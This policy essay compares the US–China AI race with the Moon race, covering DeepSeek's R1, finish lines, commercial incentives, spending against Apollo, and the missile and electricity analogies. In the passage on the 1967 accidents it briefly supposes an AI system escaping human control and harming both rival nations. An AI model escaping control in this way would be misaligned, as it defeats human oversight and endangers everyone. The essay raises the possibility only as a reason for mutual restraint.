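Americans who want to win the AI race often compare it with the space race, which their country won. They made this comparison well before DeepSeek became famous. A 2019 article asking whether America was "ceding the future of AI to China" recalled the shock of Sputnik, and The Intercept (2019) criticised the article for "maximum alarm and minimum meaning". The comparison is useful mostly because of how the two races differ. The Moon race was easier to slow down than the AI race is, but the two sides had less reason to slow down.

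### The "Sputnik moment"

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that cost far less to build than OpenAI's models. Six days later, the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment" in a post (Fortune, 2025). The next day, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) attributes the fall to fears that efficient models would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips.

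Politicians and investors drew different lessons from R1. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, wanted Congress to do more, and warned in a speech headed *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that "if Congress does not lead the way, we are going to fall behind". Fist, in *Fist House SST Testimony*, recommended federal action on research, energy and talent. By contrast, Rampell (2025), a partner at Andreessen's firm, asked for open models and light regulation in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, and praised Trump for discarding Biden's orders on AI. Trump called R1 "a wakeup call for our industries", as Steidler reports in *China's DeepSeek AI Coup*.

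The original Sputnik led to a new government agency and a large public programme, so that history supports Schumer's conclusion better than Andreessen's. *How to Respond to the Chinese AI Challenge* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) reports that Lina Khan, who had chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, was sceptical of calls to prop up American AI companies and weaken regulation.

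Other critics said that R1 was nothing like Sputnik. In RUSI's *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, Huw Roberts pointed out that Sputnik alarmed Americans because the Soviets seemed to have overtaken them, while DeepSeek was still behind. DeepSeek had also bought its Nvidia chips before Washington restricted them. Roberts thought a real Sputnik moment might come slowly, if China put cheap models to work across its economy while American companies chased larger ones. In *DeepSeek and the not-so-Sputnik moment*, Malik (2025) wrote that the analogy revealed less about DeepSeek than about "American neuroses".

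The critics are right that DeepSeek's R1 model didn't prove that China led in AI, but Sputnik didn't prove that the Soviets led in missiles either. In both cases, one impressive feat caused more alarm than the evidence justified.

Liu and Widder compared how officials, state media and internet users in the two countries discussed DeepSeek. American officials took DeepSeek's use of Nvidia chips as a sign that export controls were leaking and should be tightened. Chinese state media took it as a sign that the controls had failed and that China should rely on itself. Liu and Widder argue that talk of a race justifies spending and restrictions, which people then cite as evidence of the race. They describe well how the same event can give each government a reason to go faster, but they go too far in saying that the race is not a fact, since the companies would be competing whatever anyone called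 it.

### Seven questions about the two races

| | Race to the Moon | AI race | Effect on restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a finish line? | Yes, a landing and safe return | None that anyone has agreed on | Mostly harder |
| Who runs? | Governments | Mainly companies | Harder |
| Can rivals see each other's progress? | Flights yes, plans no | Released models yes, internal ones no | Mixed |
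| What does the winner get? | Prestige | Income, and perhaps military power | Harder |
| Can winning harm the winner? | Only a few astronauts were at risk | Possibly everyone | Easier, if both see the danger |
| Does progress help the rival? | Very little | A great deal | Mostly easier |
| What would stop a runner? | Victory or budget cuts | A law, an agreement, an accident or a lack of money | Mostly harder |

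Apollo had a single clear goal, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* observes. After six landings, NASA told Congress that it had met the programme's objectives and needed no more money for it. AI has no such goal. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, asked what the two countries were racing towards, since machine learning is "a vast toolbox" for everything from recognising objects to composing symphonies. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* also rejects the idea of one finish line and one victor. People who expect recursive self-improvement would answer that there is a point beyond which nobody can catch the leader, but they can't say where it is. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, questions whether the first country to reach that point would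 win permanently. Without a finish line the race won't end by itself, and negotiators have to choose where to stop it. But a country that pauses has not necessarily lost, because there may be no finish line for its rival to reach first.

Governments ran the Moon race and were the only customers for what it produced. Congress could slow Apollo by cutting its budget, as it eventually did, and Khrushchev kept the Soviet Union out of the race for three years by declining to fund a Moon program. American AI companies raise their own money and sell to the public, so a president who wanted to slow them down would need a law or their consent. Beijing has more power over its companies, but they also have customers and shareholders. These commercial interests make an agreement harder to carry out in both countries. They also give companies a reason to lobby against one, although NASA's contractors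 had a similar interest in Apollo.

For much of the Moon race, Washington couldn't tell whether the Soviet Union was holding back or hiding a programme. AI developers can test a rival's model on the day it comes out, but they can't see models the rival keeps to itself, and they have only a rough idea of the computing power behind them. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. It mapped more than 1,000 sites and put the total at over 24 gigawatts, or 43 percent of the 56 gigawatts in the United States. Goldman Sachs had put the share at 60 percent in mid-2025, according to Wallstreetcn's *AI大战*, while Epoch AI's estimates of AI chips imply 14 percent. The figures differ partly because many data centres contain few AI chips. Two governments starting talks would therefore know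 much more about each other's released models than about each other's unreleased models and computing power, which is a reason to begin an agreement with declarations and counts of what each side has.

Reaching the Moon brought prestige but no income, while AI developers earn money long before anyone wins the race. Chinese AI models bring in about $10.7 billion a year, and OpenAI and Anthropic together report roughly ten times that, according to *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* adds that space technology largely affected telecommunications and aerospace, while people expect AI to affect every part of the economy. Rampell describes the space race as mainly a contest over the next weapons of war, which fits the missiles of 1957 better than Apollo. An AI company that slows down loses sales immediately, and its government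 may fear losing military power as well. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) notes that victories in earlier races haven't lasted long or meant much. If the same is true of AI, the racers are overestimating what they would lose through restraint.

Both Moon programmes had fatal accidents in 1967. A fire during a launch rehearsal killed three American astronauts in January, and the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died in April when his parachute failed. Each country then went about a year and a half without launching a crew while its engineers fixed the spacecraft, though neither had asked the other to wait. These pauses show that rivals will stop in the middle of a race once a danger is undeniable. But each programme endangered only its own crews, so neither side had any reason to want the other to be careful. An AI system that escaped human control could harm both the country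 that built it and its rival, which gives the United States and China a motive for mutual restraint that the Moon racers lacked. That motive is only as strong as each government's belief in the danger, and AI has not yet had an accident that makes the danger as hard to deny as the 1967 accidents did.

AI is easier to copy than rockets were. An American rocket engine was no use to a Soviet designer who had never seen inside it. Rampell contrasts rockets, which take a year to replace after an explosion, with software, which anyone can copy instantly. DeepSeek built R1 with American chips and Nvidia's software, then published the model, and RUSI expected Western companies to build on DeepSeek's methods with more computing power. If the leader slows down, a follower therefore has less to copy, whereas pausing Apollo would not have slowed the Soviet Moon rocket. Copying also makes a lead hard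 to keep, which weakens the case for racing to get one, although a published model cannot be recalled, even by agreement.

Budget cuts slowed the Moon race, and the American landing all but ended it. The AI race has no comparable finish line at which developers would stop. A law or an agreement could slow them, but only if politicians want one. A serious accident might persuade the politicians, but it could do great harm. Otherwise, the race will slow only if the money runs out, as it began to do for NASA in 1967.

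### What each race costs

| Spending | Amount | Share of national output | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $25.8 billion ($309 billion in 2025 dollars) | About 3% of one year's output, spread over 14 years | Rockets, spacecraft, operations, buildings, salaries and overheads |
| Apollo's peak year, 1966 | $3.0 billion | 0.4% | Apollo's own funding, without the rest of NASA |
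| Five American companies, 2026 | Over $800 billion | About 2.5% | All capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle |
| Chinese companies, 2026 | $139 billion | About 0.6% | Capital spending on AI infrastructure |

The total for Apollo comes from The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* and the peak from the Congressional Research Service. Dreier, who compiled the Planetary Society's data, calculates that a programme taking the same share of the American economy in 2020 would have cost $655 billion, or about 3 percent of that year's output. The American AI figure is a projection from Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), and the Chinese one comes from Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*. The 2026 shares assume output of about $32 trillion in the United States and about $22 trillion in China.

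On these figures, the five companies are spending about six times the share of the economy that Apollo took at its peak. In one year, they will spend almost as large a share as Apollo did in all 14 years combined.

The comparison is inexact because capital spending covers buildings, chips and other equipment, but not the salaries and running costs that the Apollo total includes. It also covers things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business accounted for about $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in capital spending in the third quarter. The companies also build some of their data centres abroad. But even if only half of the $800 billion went on AI in the United States, the share would still be three times Apollo's peak.

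The four largest spenders raised their planned spending from about $640 billion in January to between $720 and $740 billion by October, according to Fitzgerald, who leaves out Oracle. In June the Carnegie Endowment estimated spending by the biggest American technology companies at $670 billion, or about 2 percent of output. Unlike spending on Apollo, AI spending may keep growing for years. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that building data centres will take an average of 3.6 percent of American output from 2025 to 2032, more than railways, electrification or highways took during their booms.

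Rhodium's estimate puts China's spending on AI at about a sixth of the United States', but that is still a larger share of its economy than the Americans spent on Apollo in 1966. The estimate covers internet companies, Huawei, the state telephone companies, AI developers and data-centre operators. Goldman Sachs thinks such comparisons understate the Chinese effort, because data centres cost much less to build in China and the government leads much of the investment. It cites a plan to put 2 trillion yuan into computing networks between 2026 and 2030. Spread evenly, that would add 0.3 percent of output a year, or less if some of the money passes through companies that Rhodium already counts.

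Spending on this scale could slow the race by using up the money available to pay for it. Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle had $191 billion of cash left after their investments in 2025, but only $14 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Rhodium Group. They increasingly borrow to make up the difference. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 16 billion yuan more than they brought in over the same six months. Logan Wright, who co-wrote Rhodium's report, told the New York Times that a lack of finance would probably matter more to China in the long run than a lack of chips.

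DeepSeek's founder seems to have come to a similar view. In 2024 he said that money had never been the company's problem, but *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models".

If investors lost patience in both countries at once, the race would slow without an agreement, as the Moon race did. But they might easily lose patience in one country first, which would give the other a chance to pull ahead. A shortage of money also wouldn't make developers more careful. A company that needed revenue to pay its lenders might cut safety research before it cut spending on its next model.

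The money already committed also makes a deliberate slowdown harder. In October Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, about three times what Apollo cost in today's money. It will have to pay for much of the computing capacity it has ordered even if it has no better model to run on it. Google would lose less if a limit applied only to training, because it could still use its data centres to serve customers with existing models. Under a limit on all computing power, it would be paying for equipment it couldn't use.

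### Missiles, germs and electricity

The missile race resembles the AI race more closely than the Moon race does. It had no finish line, each side feared that the other would gain the power to dictate to it, and both populations would have suffered in a nuclear war. That shared danger helped to produce the arms limits of 1972. But missiles earned no money, and there was no risk that a missile in its silo would act on its own. Biological weapons are a better comparison for the danger of an accident that spreads, since the anthrax that escaped in Sverdlovsk killed Soviet citizens. Work on biological weapons, like work on dangerous AI, is also hard to tell apart from civilian research. This similarity is unwelcome because the ban on biological weapons failed to restrain the Soviet Union.

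Electricity is a better comparison than the space race for how people use AI. Companies built the power networks and sold electricity to almost everyone. According to Jeffrey Ding's account of such technologies, being a few months behind the inventor mattered little. Nobody negotiated a treaty to slow electrification, and there was little apparent reason to do so.

People who compare AI to electricity tend to find the idea of a slowdown absurd, while people who compare it to a missile tend to find a slowdown urgent. Both comparisons are partly right, because training the next frontier model raises the fears that missiles did, while running an existing model in a hospital or factory is more like supplying the building with electricity. An agreement could in principle limit training without restricting the use of existing models, but the same chips can both train models and run them.
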